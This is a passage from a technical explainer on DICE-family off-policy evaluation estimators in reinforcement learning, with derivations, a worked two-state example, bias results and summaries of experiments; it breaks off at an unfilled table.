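and the recovery rule is just w = γP^πQ* − Q*. The expression in the square is the Bellman residual of Q in an environment where every reward is zero. Its values at the optimum are exactly the occupancy ratios, which Nachum and Dai call perhaps the most intriguing result of the DualDICE paper.

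Minimizing the squared term alone would give Q = 0, with no residual anywhere. The other term is smaller when Q is lower at the start. Lowering Q there creates residuals, and the squared term weights each residual by how common its state-action pair is in the logs. The minimizing Q therefore has large residuals at pairs that π visits often but that are rare in the logs.

### The original derivation

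In the DualDICE paper, Nachum and colleagues reached this result by a different route, without stating the theorem. They started from the fact that ½mx² − nx, for positive m, is smallest at x = n/m. If m is a pair's frequency in the logs and n its frequency under π, the minimum is at the occupancy ratio. Doing this for all pairs at once gives the problem

min_x ½ E_D[ x(s,a)² ] − E_{d^π}[ x(s,a) ]

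whose solution is x = w. The second average is over d^π, which the analyst can't sample. The authors therefore replaced x with a new function ν, defined by

ν(s,a) = x(s,a) + γP^πν(s,a)

This is the Bellman equation for an environment that pays x as its reward, so ν is a Q-function for that reward. The average of x under d^π must therefore equal (1−γ) times the average of ν at the start. It can also be checked directly. Writing out the average of ν − γP^πν under d^π gives the discounted average of ν at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, minus the same series from step 1 onwards. Everything cancels except step 0. This leaves

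min_ν ½ E_D[ ( ν(s,a) − γP^πν(s,a) )² ] − (1−γ) · E[ ν(s_0,a_0) ]

Setting ν = −Q turns this into the quadratic problem above. Nachum and Dai point out that the change of variables is another way of applying Fenchel-Rockafellar duality, since it relies on the same relation between P^π and its transpose.

### Solving the two-state example

Each pair makes up a quarter of the logs, γ is 0.5, and the next action is always "switch". Write x for ν(1, switch) and y for ν(2, switch). The residuals at these pairs are x − y/2 and y − x/2. The "stay" values of ν each appear in only one residual, so the best choice makes those residuals zero: ν(1, stay) = x/2 and ν(2, stay) = y/2. The remaining problem is to minimise

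1/8 · [ (x − y/2)² + (y − x/2)² ] − x/2

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives u − v/2 = 2, where u and v are the two residuals. Doing the same for y gives v = u/2. So u = 8/3 and v = 4/3, which are the weights in the earlier table. Solving for the function ν gives ν(1, switch) = 40/9 and ν(2, switch) = 32/9.

As before, the weights 8/3 and 4/3 give the true policy value of 1/3. The minimum of the objective is 10/9 − 20/9 = −10/9, which is −D_f at d^π. Neither this minimum nor ν at the start estimates the policy's value, because neither depends on the reward.

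### Using the conjugate again

In this example each action has only one possible next state, so a single record is enough to compute a residual. In a random environment, P^πν is an average over next states that may never occur twice in the logs. The objective squares this average, so replacing it with the value from a single next state gives a biased result. Even if we knew the best ν, we would have the same difficulty computing the weights from its residuals.

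Nachum and colleagues solve both problems with the conjugate. Since ½x² is its own conjugate,

½x² = max_ζ [ x·ζ − ½ζ² ]

and the maximum is at ζ = x. Applying this to the residual at every pair, and collecting the maximising numbers into one function ζ(s,a), gives the saddle-point problem

min_ν max_ζ E_D[ ( ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′) ) · ζ(s,a) − ½ζ(s,a)² ] − (1−γ) · E[ ν(s_0,a_0) ]

As in the Lagrangian L, the next state appears only in a product with ζ, so one next state per record is enough. For any fixed ν, the best ζ is the residual of ν. At the saddle point, ζ is therefore the occupancy ratio and gives the weights directly.

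With ν = −Q, the new objective is the reward-free Lagrangian L_0(Q,ζ) from the previous section minus ½E_D[ζ²]. The DualDICE objective is therefore quadratic in ζ but still linear in ν.

The same steps work for other convex functions. Nachum and Dai apply f to the ratio and its conjugate f_* to the residual, while Nachum and colleagues do the reverse. The table uses Nachum and Dai's notation, and its last column gives the residuals of ν at the two "switch" pairs of the example.

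| Penalty on the ratio ζ | Penalty on the residual x | Residual at the optimum | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ζ² | ½x² | w | 8/3 and 4/3 |
| ⅓\|ζ\|³ | ⅔\|x\|^(3/2) | w² | 64/9 and 16/9 |

The ratio is the same in both rows. Only ν and its residuals change.

### The algorithm

In practice, ν and ζ are usually neural networks. Besides supplying the inputs listed earlier, the analyst chooses a convex penalty, and then repeats these steps:

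1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) and a batch of initial states s_0.
2. Draw an action a′ from π in each next state, and an action a_0 from π in each initial state.
3. Compute the saddle-point objective as an average over the two batches.
4. Change the parameters of ν by a small step that lowers the objective, and those of ζ by a small step that raises it.

After the last repetition, the estimate of ρ(π) is the average of ζ(s,a)·r over the logs.

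The first two updates in the two-state example show how ν and ζ interact. Suppose both start at zero, and each update takes a step of size 1 in ν and then moves ζ all the way to its best response. At first only the initial-state term has a nonzero slope, so the first update raises ν(1, switch) to 0.5 and leaves the rest of ν unchanged. The residual at (1, switch) is now 0.5, so ζ there moves towards its correct value of 8/3. But (2, switch) leads back to state 1, so its residual is −0.25, and ζ there moves away from its correct value of 4/3. The second update raises ν(2, switch) to 0.125, which begins to correct this error. The influence of the starting state thus spreads through ν one transition at a time.

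### How large the error can be

For the quadratic penalty, Nachum and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the estimate by a quantity of order

ε_approx + ε_opt + 1/√N

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of records. The bound assumes that the occupancy ratio and the rewards are bounded and that the records are independent samples, though the authors say that the results extend to a single long trajectory if its distant steps are nearly independent.

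The approximation error ε_approx reflects how well the chosen function classes can represent ν and ζ. It also includes any mismatch between the fitted ζ and the residuals of the fitted ν. The optimisation error ε_opt measures how far training stopped from the saddle point of the sample objective. More data does not directly reduce either error. Larger networks can reduce the approximation error, but they make the optimisation harder to analyse.

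The paper proves that when ν and ζ are linear combinations of fixed features, the optimisation error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps of stochastic gradient descent, or exponentially with a variance-reduced version, under conditions on the features. It leaves the size of this error for neural networks as an open problem.

The bound is on the squared error, so if only the last term were nonzero, the bound on the typical error would shrink as N^(−1/4), and halving it would take 16 times as much data. With known weights, halving the standard error takes four times as much. The slower rate comes from the proof, which bounds the squared error in the weights by how far the sample objective can differ from the true one, so the actual error may fall faster. The constants also grow with the horizon because they include the factor (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 3 in the two-state example and 199 at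 γ = 0.99.

*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that DualDICE gives the same estimate as fitted Q-evaluation, an older method that learns the Q-function by repeated regression, when both use suitable linear functions. If ν and ζ are linear in the same features, the penalty doesn't affect the estimate. The objective is linear in ν, so its slope in ν must be zero at the saddle point. This gives as many equations as ζ has parameters, and if they have a unique solution, they determine ζ whatever the penalty. The choice of penalty therefore matters mainly for other function classes and for how well training works.

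### The 2019 experiments

Nachum and colleagues tested DualDICE mainly against ratio estimators based on temporal differences (TD). These estimators adjust the state ratios until the ratios satisfy the flow balance, and they need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Nachum and colleagues ran each experiment with 20 random seeds and reported medians and quartiles.

The first test used the taxi grid world of Liu and colleagues, with γ = 0.995. The optimum was computed exactly with matrix operations, so training difficulties could not affect the results. DualDICE and the TD method were about equally accurate. However, the test did not evaluate DualDICE in the behaviour-agnostic setting, because ν was made to depend only on the state to match the TD method, and this version of DualDICE needs the ratio π/π_b.

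The control tasks used neural networks and the full method. In Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the target policy mixed a trained policy, with weight 0.7, with random actions. The behaviour policies were at least as random as the target policy. In Reacher, a robot-arm task with continuous actions, the target and behaviour policies added different amounts of noise to a trained policy.

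| Task | Logged data | Target policy's value | Value of the most different behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 200 episodes of 250 steps | about 0.8 | about 0.1 |
| Reacher | 1,000 episodes of 40 steps | about −0.12 | about −0.50 |

DualDICE came close to the target policy's value in both tasks, and was more accurate when the behaviour policy was more similar to the target. The TD method did worse, especially when it had to estimate the behaviour policy from the logs. On Cartpole it approached the correct value only when the two policies were similar, and on Reacher it was too unstable in training to learn anything. Another baseline learned Q^π by minimising Bellman errors. On Reacher with the noisiest behaviour policy, its estimates were below −0.4, much closer to the behaviour policy's value than to the target's.

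These results show that the method can work with continuous states and unknown logging probabilities. But the tests were fairly easy in that each dataset came from a single, noisier version of the target policy, so the logs probably covered most of what the target policy does. The learning rates also came from a search, and an analyst who has only logs can't compare settings by their error because the true value is unknown.

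A further experiment compared penalties of the form |x|^p/p on the residual, with p equal to 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. The task was to walk to a corner of a 10 × 10 grid, again with neural networks. The best choice was consistently p = 1.5, often by a wide margin, although the quadratic had seemed the natural one. The Cartpole and Reacher experiments also used p = 1.5, so the paper's error bound, which is for the quadratic, does not cover them. The paper attributes the differences to the stability of the optimisation and leaves a fuller explanation to future work.

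Researchers have also tried different penalties when learning new policies from logged data. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) builds a family of adjustable functions that includes several earlier choices. The penalty matters more in policy learning than in policy evaluation because it changes which policy is optimal.

In a 2026 comparison by Biswas and colleagues, DualDICE had a higher average squared error than their own new estimator in all six environments. In four of them, it also did worse than both of the later DICE estimators they tested.

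## How do the DICE estimators differ, and which are unbiased?

Each estimator that followed DualDICE had its own derivation, and they looked like separate methods. Yang and colleagues showed in 2020 that they all solve the same pair of linear programs and differ only in what they add to make the saddle point easier to find. Some of these additions change the solution, so an analyst needs to know which estimates remain correct.

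### One objective with five choices

Yang and colleagues start from the Lagrangian L(Q,ζ), which is linear in both functions, and extend it to

(1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] + λ + E_D[ ζ(s,a) · ( α_R·r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) − λ ) ] + α_Q · E_D[ f_1(Q(s,a)) ] − α_ζ · E_D[ f_2(ζ(s,a)) ]

The search maximises this over ζ and minimises it over Q and the single number λ. The functions f_1 and f_2 are convex, for example half the square. There are five choices to make:

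- Regularise Q, by setting α_Q above zero. This penalises large values of Q and gives the objective curvature in Q.
- Regularise ζ, by setting α_ζ above zero. DualDICE does this with the penalty ½ζ².
- Include the reward (α_R = 1) or drop it (α_R = 0).
- Require ζ ≥ 0. The true ratio is never negative, so this doesn't rule it out. With a neural network, the usual way is to square the output.
- Require ζ to average one over the logs, as the true ratio does because the occupancy sums to one. The number λ enforces this. If ζ averaged more than one, raising λ would lower the objective without limit.

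When γ is below 1, the flow constraints already imply the last two requirements. Imposing these requirements can still help a search that satisfies the flow constraints only roughly.

Once the search has stopped, there are three ways to turn Q and ζ into a value. The primal estimate is (1−γ) · E[Q(s_0,a_0)] + λ, the dual estimate is E_D[ζ·r], and the Lagrangian estimate is the doubly robust combination

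(1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] + λ + E_D[ ζ(s,a) · ( r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) − λ ) ]

This last formula uses the full reward even if the search dropped it.

### Minimax weight learning

The estimator of Uehara and colleagues uses none of the five additions. They call it minimax weight learning, and it picks the weights by

min over ζ in W, max over f in F, of L_0(f,ζ)²

Here L_0 is the reward-free Lagrangian with f in place of Q, and W and F are the classes of functions the analyst allows. The square only makes the optimisation convenient. Limiting F stops f from growing without bound, as a penalty does elsewhere. If F is a kernel class, only the search over ζ remains, as in the 2018 estimator of Liu and colleagues.

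Swapping the two roles gives minimax Q-function learning, which looks for a Q whose Bellman residuals average to zero under every weighting in a class. The doubly robust variant runs both searches and puts the resulting Q and ζ into L(Q,ζ).

### GenDICE and the undiscounted case

Some processes have no natural end and no reason to favour early rewards. The usual measure of a policy is then its long-run average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. The start term in the flow constraints has the factor 1−γ, so it disappears, and the constraints require only that visits equal arrivals.

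In the two-state example, this leaves d(1, switch) = d(2, switch), with both "stay" entries at zero. Any common value, including zero, satisfies this equation. Requiring the visits to sum to one sets both "switch" entries to 1/2, which gives weights of 2 and 2 and an average reward of 1/2. Normalisation is therefore essential at γ = 1, because the data alone cannot fix the scale of the weights.

DualDICE has no such requirement. At γ = 1 its start term vanishes too, so ν = 0 minimises the objective and every weight is zero. When γ is just below 1, the difficulty is that ν becomes large. In the example, ν(1, switch) rises from 4.4 at γ = 0.5 to about 200 at γ = 0.99.

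*GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases. It replaces d in the flow constraints with ζ times the frequency in the log, then minimises an f-divergence between the two sides plus a penalty proportional to (E_D[ζ] − 1)². Such a penalty normally enforces its constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, which makes the gradients very noisy. Here any positive weight is enough, because the true ratio makes both the divergence and the penalty zero.

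Like DualDICE, GenDICE uses the conjugate to obtain a saddle-point problem. GenDICE recommends the χ² divergence, which is built from (x−1)². The Kullback-Leibler divergence did noticeably worse in the paper's comparison, perhaps because of the exponential in its conjugate.

In the GenDICE paper's tests with γ between 0.95 and 1, GenDICE remained stable while DualDICE became unstable as γ grew. With γ = 1, GenDICE ended in a trivial solution if the normalisation penalty was removed. The paper also uses GenDICE to rank the pages of a network from a sample of its links, a problem with no rewards or actions.

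### GradientDICE's objection

In *GradientDICE*, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) argued that GenDICE's design is inconsistent. An f-divergence is meant for probability distributions, but during the search the weighted frequencies need not sum to one or even be positive. The Kullback-Leibler formula can then go below zero, and the true ratio may no longer minimize it. The χ² version avoids this only if ζ is never negative.

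GenDICE keeps ζ non-negative by squaring the network's output or applying a similar function. The objective is convex in ζ, but with the square it need not be convex in the network's parameters, so gradient steps are no longer guaranteed to reach the saddle point. Without the square, the saddle point is no longer guaranteed to be the true ratio. Both problems remain even with a finite table of states and actions.

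Their counterexample has one state, two equally likely actions and γ = 1, so both correct weights are 1. Each weight is the square of a parameter. If the two parameters and the critic are zero and the normalisation multiplier is −1, every gradient is zero and the search stops with both weights at zero. However, this point is unstable, since gradient steps would enlarge any small nonzero parameter. The example disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that GenDICE usually gets stuck.

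GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a squared distance. It minimises

½ Σ_{s,a} (violation of the flow constraint at (s,a))² / d^D(s,a)

plus the same normalisation penalty. A square is never negative, whatever the sign of ζ, so the positivity requirement can go. Below γ = 1 the flow constraints have one solution. At γ = 1, the authors use the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about non-negative matrices, to show that all solutions are multiples of the true occupancy as long as the policy can get from every pair to every other. Normalisation then selects the right multiple.

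Zhang, Liu and Whiteson prove that GradientDICE converges with linear functions. At γ = 1, their proof needs a small penalty on the parameters of ζ, which biases the result. They show that the bias vanishes as the penalty shrinks, but under conditions that are restrictive outside the tabular case.

The GradientDICE paper compares the methods on a 13-state chain with six discount factors from 0.1 to 1. GradientDICE ended with a lower error than GenDICE in four of the six tasks with tabular estimates and in five with linear ones, and its learning curves were steadier in all of them. DualDICE did best at γ = 0.1 and became unstable as γ rose. On Reacher with neural networks, GenDICE and GradientDICE finished with similar errors. The learning rates were tuned against the true answers, so these results compare the methods at their best.

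### Where each estimator sits

The table places the estimators by Yang and colleagues' five choices.

| Estimator | Penalty on Q | Penalty on ζ | Reward in the search | ζ ≥ 0 | ζ averages one | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualDICE | no | yes | no | no | no | dual |
| Minimax weight learning | no | no | no | no | no | dual |
| Its doubly robust variant | no | no | yes | no | no | Lagrangian |
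| GenDICE | yes | no | no | yes | yes | dual |
| GradientDICE | yes | no | no | no | yes | dual |
| AlgaeDICE form | no | yes | yes | no | no | built for policy learning |
| LSTDQ | optional | optional | optional | no | no | primal or dual |
| BestDICE | no | yes | optional | yes | yes | dual |

The GenDICE row is slightly simplified. With the χ² divergence, GenDICE's penalty on the critic is ¼E_D[ζQ²], so how much each pair counts depends on the current weights. The penalty in Yang and colleagues' form has no such weighting, and GradientDICE fits that form exactly.

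LSTDQ is a least-squares method that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. If Q and ζ are both linear in the same features φ, every unbiased combination without the two redundant requirements gives the LSTDQ estimate

(1−γ) · E[φ(s_0,a_0)]ᵀ · M⁻¹ · E_D[ r·φ(s,a) ], with M = E_D[ φ(s,a) · ( φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′) )ᵀ ]

BestDICE is the combination that Yang and colleagues arrived at through their experiments.

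### Which estimates are unbiased

Yang and colleagues call an estimate unbiased if it equals the true value given unlimited data and a fully solved saddle-point problem. All three estimates are unbiased when neither function has a penalty, but none is unbiased in general when both do. Their theorem covers the eight combinations in which only one function has a penalty.

A penalty on one function leaves the objective linear in the other, so the unpenalized function still enforces its constraints on the penalized one exactly. The penalty therefore usually distorts the unpenalized function rather than the penalized one.

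When only ζ is penalised, the objective is still linear in Q, so minimising over Q enforces every flow constraint. Only d^π satisfies these constraints, so ζ = w and the dual estimate is exact, whatever the penalty and whether or not the objective includes the reward. Requiring ζ to be positive and normalised doesn't change this, because w already has both properties.

Q, however, must now satisfy a Bellman equation with α_ζ · f_2′(w) subtracted from the reward. In the two-state example, with the penalty ½ζ² and α_ζ = 1, the subtracted amount averages 20/9 under the target policy, so the primal estimate is 1/3 − 20/9, or about −1.89.

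With a penalty on Q alone and the reward included, the roles are reversed, so the primal estimate is exact and the dual estimate is biased. The maximisation over an unrestricted ζ enforces the Bellman equation, which gives Q = Q^π. But the penalty adds a term to the flow constraints, as if additional processes were starting at the logged pairs, and this distorts ζ. With the penalty ½Q² and α_Q = 1, the dual estimate is too high by the average of (Q^π)² over the logs. In the example this average is 23/18, so the dual estimate is 1.61 instead of 0.33.

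In this case, normalisation shifts Q by a constant, but the λ in the primal estimate cancels the shift. The case with normalisation is described as biased in the proof in the paper's appendix. That is true of Q but not of the primal estimate.

Requiring ζ ≥ 0 causes a bias here. A non-negative ζ can only force Q to be at least R + γP^πQ, and the penalty may then make Q larger than its true value. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, the true value falls to −2/3 and Q^π becomes negative everywhere, so the penalty pulls Q up towards zero. The primal and Lagrangian estimates are then both −0.60, and the dual estimate is −0.20. With the original rewards, Q^π is positive and the primal estimate would still be right, so "biased" in the theorem means that the estimate is not guaranteed to be right in general.

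If the search penalises Q but drops the reward, the correct Q is zero everywhere. A penalty such as ½Q² has zero slope there, so it leaves the flow constraints unchanged and ζ = w. GenDICE and GradientDICE rely on this. The primal estimate is also zero whatever the policy, so it can't be used to evaluate one.

The Lagrangian estimate is doubly robust, meaning it is exact if either Q or ζ is correct. The table uses the two-state example with half-square penalties of weight 1. The true value is 0.33.

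| Penalty on | Reward in the search | ζ ≥ 0 | Primal | Dual | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | yes | no | exact | biased (1.61) | exact |
| Q | yes | yes | biased | biased | biased |
| Q | no | either | biased (0) | exact | exact |
| ζ | yes | either | biased (−1.89) | exact | exact |
| ζ | no | either | biased (−2.22) | exact | exact |

Counting each "either" as two combinations, the dual estimate is exact in six of the eight and the primal estimate in one.

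These results are for a fixed policy, but the same programs can also learn a policy. AlgaeDICE maximises the penalised value over π. OptiDICE optimises the occupancy itself and then extracts a policy from it, as *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. When the policy is not fixed, the flow constraints allow many occupancies instead of one, so the penalty changes the answer. *AlberDICE* (2023) notes that OptiDICE's program gives the optimal policy's occupancy without the penalty.

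### What happens with restricted functions

The theorem assumes no function approximation, so Q and ζ can take any value at any state-action pair. This is true of a table but not of a linear model or a network of limited size. The argument for the dual estimate relies on this freedom because Q must test the flow constraint at every pair separately.

Suppose that Q in the two-state example may depend on the state but not on the action. The constraint then requires only that total visits to each state balance, and many sets of weights satisfy it. The penalty ½ζ² selects the smallest of them. With unlimited data and the reward left out of the optimization, the weights for (1, stay), (1, switch), (2, stay) and (2, switch) are 1.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, instead of the correct 0, 8/3, 0 and 4/3. They give a dual estimate of 0.30. Including the reward changes the weights and gives 0.35. The theorem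 lists both versions as unbiased, but neither gives the correct value of 1/3, and the choice of α_R now affects the estimate.

Regularisation bias can therefore return in practice. Chen and colleagues warn that this bias and the bias from truncating large weights can dominate the error when the target policy and the logs overlap little. A mismatch between the task and the model also causes bias. In *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), bias dominated the errors of DualDICE and GenDICE on two sepsis-treatment benchmarks, where episodes end after a finite time and the true value is undiscounted.

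### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the combinations on three tasks, with 400 logged trajectories for each and γ = 0.99 in most runs. Each task had two main datasets, and the behaviour policy was closer to the target policy in one than in the other.

| Task | Target policy | Behaviour policies |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: walk to the corner of a 10 × 10 grid | optimal policy with 10% random actions | 70% and 30% random actions |
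| Cartpole | trained policy with 30% random actions | 45% and 35% random actions |
| Reacher | trained policy with noise of standard deviation 0.1 | standard deviations 0.4 and 0.2 |

The dual estimate with a penalty on ζ was the most accurate across the tasks and datasets. Primal estimates were much worse. The Lagrangian estimate was sometimes as good as the dual one, but it varied more.

The next experiments scaled or shifted the rewards during training and converted the estimates back to the original scale afterwards. On Grid with linear functions, the three estimates eventually agreed when the rewards were unchanged. When the rewards were multiplied by 10 or 100, or increased by 5 or 10, the primal estimates failed to converge in the same number of training steps. The experiments with neural networks covered all three tasks, with rewards multiplied by 10 or shifted by 5 or 10. The dual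 estimates stayed roughly the same, while the primal and Lagrangian estimates were sensitive to the changes. Adding a slowly updated copy of the Q network improved the primal estimates on Reacher but did not remove this sensitivity.

None of these changes affects the correct ζ, since the occupancy doesn't depend on the rewards. But Q^π grows with the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward raises it by 10/(1−γ), which is 1,000 at γ = 0.99, and a network that starts near zero needs many small steps to reach values that large.

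The dual estimate's advantage over the doubly robust one is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that double robustness gave no benefit because neither Q nor ζ was exactly right in practice. The error formula from earlier multiplies the mistake in ζ by the Bellman residual of Q. The dual estimate is the special case Q = 0, where the residual is just the reward. Adding Q therefore helps only if the residuals, once multiplied by the mistake in ζ, give a smaller overall error than the rewards would.

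A penalty on ζ works against this, because it distorts Q even when the search succeeds. With the penalty ½ζ² and α_ζ = 1, the residuals at the solution equal w. In the two-state example, they are 8/3 and 4/3 at the "switch" pairs, where the rewards are only 0 and 1. If Q is at this solution and ζ is 10% too high everywhere, the dual estimate is 0.37 and the Lagrangian estimate is 0.56. A smaller α_ζ would reduce the distortion, but also the curvature that the penalty is there to provide.

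The dual estimates were more accurate with a penalty on ζ than with a penalty on Q. Penalising Q with the reward included gave visibly biased results, as expected from the theorem. With a penalty on ζ, including the reward made little difference. Normalisation was essential at γ = 1 and made training steadier at γ < 1.

Removing the positivity requirement made training less stable and the estimates less accurate. GradientDICE dropped positivity to get a convergence proof, but that proof is for linear functions. With a neural network, the objective is not convex in the parameters anyway, so squaring the output loses no convergence guarantee, and it rules out negative weights, which cannot be correct.

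Based on these results, Yang and colleagues recommended BestDICE with the reward included. In a further comparison, it was more stable and more accurate than minimax weight learning, that method's Q-function counterpart, and the doubly robust combination of the two. The evidence for this configuration is limited because they chose it on the same three tasks they used to show its advantage, they selected learning rates through a search, and every behaviour policy was a noisier version of the target policy.

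## Why is the saddle point hard to train, and can it be avoided?

BestDICE, the configuration that Yang and colleagues recommended, still has to find a saddle point by gradient steps, and an analyst who has only logs can't easily tell how well the search went. Researchers have tried shortening the search, replacing it, and correcting the ratio it produces.

### Why gradient steps spiral

The simplest saddle-point problem is to minimise xy over x while maximising it over y. The saddle point is at x = 0 and y = 0. Moving x downhill and y uphill at the same time, with step size η, gives

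x ← x − η·y  and  y ← y + η·x

Each update multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point, x² + y², by 1 + η², where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. If x is updated first and its new value is used to update y, the point (x, y) circles the saddle point forever without converging to it.

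The Lagrangian without penalties has the same structure, since it is linear in Q and linear in ζ. For the reward-free version L_0 in the two-state example, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 can multiply the distance from the saddle point by up to 2.3. The growth is slower here because each state-action pair makes up only a quarter of the logs.

A penalty on one of the two variables can reverse the spiral. If we subtract ½c·y² from xy, the steps spiral inwards when c is larger than the step size η. With η = 0.1, the distance to the saddle point shrinks by about 5% per step on average if c = 1, but the distance still grows if c = 0.05. The penalty on ζ in DualDICE and BestDICE can help in the same way if it is strong enough for the step size.

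This reasoning requires the objective to be convex in one variable and concave in the other, which is generally not true when the variables are neural network parameters. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that the 2018 method of Liu and colleagues performed poorly in the paper's tests, and attributes the method's instability to min-max training.

### Why squaring a residual causes bias

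The version of DualDICE without ζ squares an average over next states, which is why a single logged next state gives a biased result. With a single next state, the expected value of the squared residual is

( ν(s,a) − γP^πν(s,a) )² + γ² · Var[ ν(s′,a′) | s,a ]

The second term doesn't shrink with more data. It favours functions ν that vary little between the possible next states, whether or not they give the right ratio.

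Suppose "switch" leads to each state with probability 1/2 in a random version of the two-state example. The target policy then spends 3/4 of its discounted time in state 1. The correct weights at the two "switch" pairs are 3 and 1, and the true value is 0.25. Minimising the objective with single-sample residuals gives weights of 2.8 and 1.2 and an estimate of 0.30, even with unlimited data.

Drawing two independent next states for the same state-action pair would remove the bias, because the product of the two residuals averages to the square of the expected residual. The difficulty is therefore called the double-sampling problem. An analyst with a simulator can return to a pair and draw again, but one who has only logs usually can't.

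DualDICE avoids the bias but requires solving a saddle-point problem. Jiang and Xie describe a similar choice for Q-functions. Squaring the Bellman error leads to the double-sampling problem, while averaging the error under a set of candidate weights avoids it but requires a search over the weights. OptiDICE avoids the saddle point by solving for the ratio in closed form, which leaves a single minimisation, but its estimates are biased in stochastic environments.

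### Why there is no held-out loss

In ordinary regression, an analyst can compare a model's predictions with the outcomes in held-out data. The logs don't contain occupancy ratios, so ζ can't be checked this way. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that this leaves no standard held-out loss for tuning a method, choosing between models or deciding when to stop training.

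The saddle-point objective is a poor substitute because it only measures violations that the critic can represent. In the earlier example, where the critic depended only on the state, the wrong weights passed every test the critic could represent, and they would also pass on any amount of new data. Even with a flexible critic, the objective's value is hard to interpret. For DualDICE it should end at minus the divergence between d^π and the logs, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

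### Semi-gradient shortcuts

Some methods that learn policies from logs steady the training by leaving out part of the gradient. OptiDICE learns a function of the state, ν(s), from residuals of the form

r + γν(s′) − ν(s)

Changing ν at one state moves the residuals of records that leave that state in one direction and the residuals of records that arrive there in the other. These effects can conflict. A semi-gradient method treats ν(s′) as a fixed number and follows only the gradient through ν(s), much as fitted Q-methods hold their regression targets fixed.

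The 2025 paper on semi-gradients analyses a simplified version called SemiDICE, which alternates between two minimisations. It fits Q(s,a) by regression to r + γν(s′), and then, with Q held fixed, it chooses ν to minimise

E_D[ ν(s) + α · f_0*( (Q(s,a) − ν(s)) / α ) ]

where f_0* is the conjugate of the penalty restricted to non-negative ratios, and α sets the penalty's strength. The first term averages ν over the logged states instead of the initial states. The regression also removes the double-sampling bias, because Q learns the average over next states before anything nonlinear happens to it.

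However, this changes what the weights mean. Setting the slope in ν(s) to zero gives, for every state,

Σ_a π_D(a|s) · ζ(s,a) = 1

where π_D(a|s) is the frequency of each action in the logs. The weights therefore compare action probabilities within a state, π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), and leave the mix of states as it was. The paper calls them a "policy correction". For a policy that always switches in the two-state example, they are 2 at both "switch" pairs, and the estimate is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Discarding the "stay" records gave the same wrong answer in the first section.

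DualDICE loses its correction for states if the gradient through ν(s′,a′) is dropped. Setting the slope in ν to zero gives the flow constraint, and the arrivals in that constraint come entirely from the ν(s′,a′) term. In the two-state example, if we dropped this part of the gradient but kept the true starting state, the only solution would be a weight of 2 for (1, switch) and zero everywhere else. The estimate would then be 0, because it would count only the first step.

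ODICE, a method by Mao and colleagues, restores part of the missing gradient by keeping the component of the next-state gradient perpendicular to the current-state gradient, so that the two can't cancel. According to the semi-gradient paper, the resulting weights lie somewhere between a policy correction and an occupancy ratio, so they aren't reliable for evaluation either.

The missing correction does little harm in policy learning. These methods usually extract a policy by weighted imitation of the logged actions, which depends only on the relative weights of actions within each state. Semi-gradients even have an advantage here, because SemiDICE's weights must average one in each state, whereas OptiDICE can give zero weight to every action in a logged state and so leave the policy there undefined. The missing correction does harm when the same weights are also used to estimate something,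 such as whether a policy stays within a cost limit. The constrained version of SemiDICE failed to stay within its limits for this reason.

The paper fixes this by keeping the policy correction and then solving for the missing state ratio. It writes the state-level flow constraints, adds a convex penalty, and takes the dual, much as DualDICE does for state-action pairs. The dual has an average inside a convex function, so the method estimates that average by fitting a helper function with regression. Multiplying the resulting state ratio by the policy correction gives an occupancy ratio. In randomly generated finite problems, averaged over 300 runs, only OptiDICE and this extraction method satisfied the flow constraints.

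The paper also tested the methods on D4RL, a collection of logged datasets from simulated robots. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated return.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE's policy correction alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the extracted state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| The 2018 method of Liu and colleagues | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

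The extracted ratio was the most accurate in all three tasks. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the evaluated policies came from SemiDICE's weights. DualDICE needs an explicit policy, so the experimenters first had to extract one, which can add error.

### FORE: repeating the flow constraint

Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), which van der Laan and Kallus introduced in July 2026, has no critic and no saddle point. It uses the flow constraint as an update rule. Given any candidate ratio ζ, the new ratio at a pair is

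(Bζ)(s′,a′) = [ (1−γ) μ_0(s′) π(a′|s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d^D(s,a) ζ(s,a) T(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) ] / d^D(s′,a′)

The numerator is the pair's share of the starts plus its discounted arrivals, with each logged record weighted by ζ. Dividing by the data frequency turns this back into a ratio. The update leaves only the true ratio w unchanged, because for w this equation is the flow constraint. B, called the adjoint Bellman operator, carries visits forwards, whereas the ordinary Bellman operator carries values backwards from later states.

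With exact frequencies in the two-state example, the update for the "switch" pairs is

- new ζ(1, switch) = 2 + ½ · [ ζ(1, stay) + ζ(2, switch) ]
- new ζ(2, switch) = ½ · [ ζ(1, switch) + ζ(2, stay) ]

and both "stay" weights become zero after the first update. Starting from weights of 1 everywhere gives:

| Updates | ζ(1, switch) | ζ(2, switch) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
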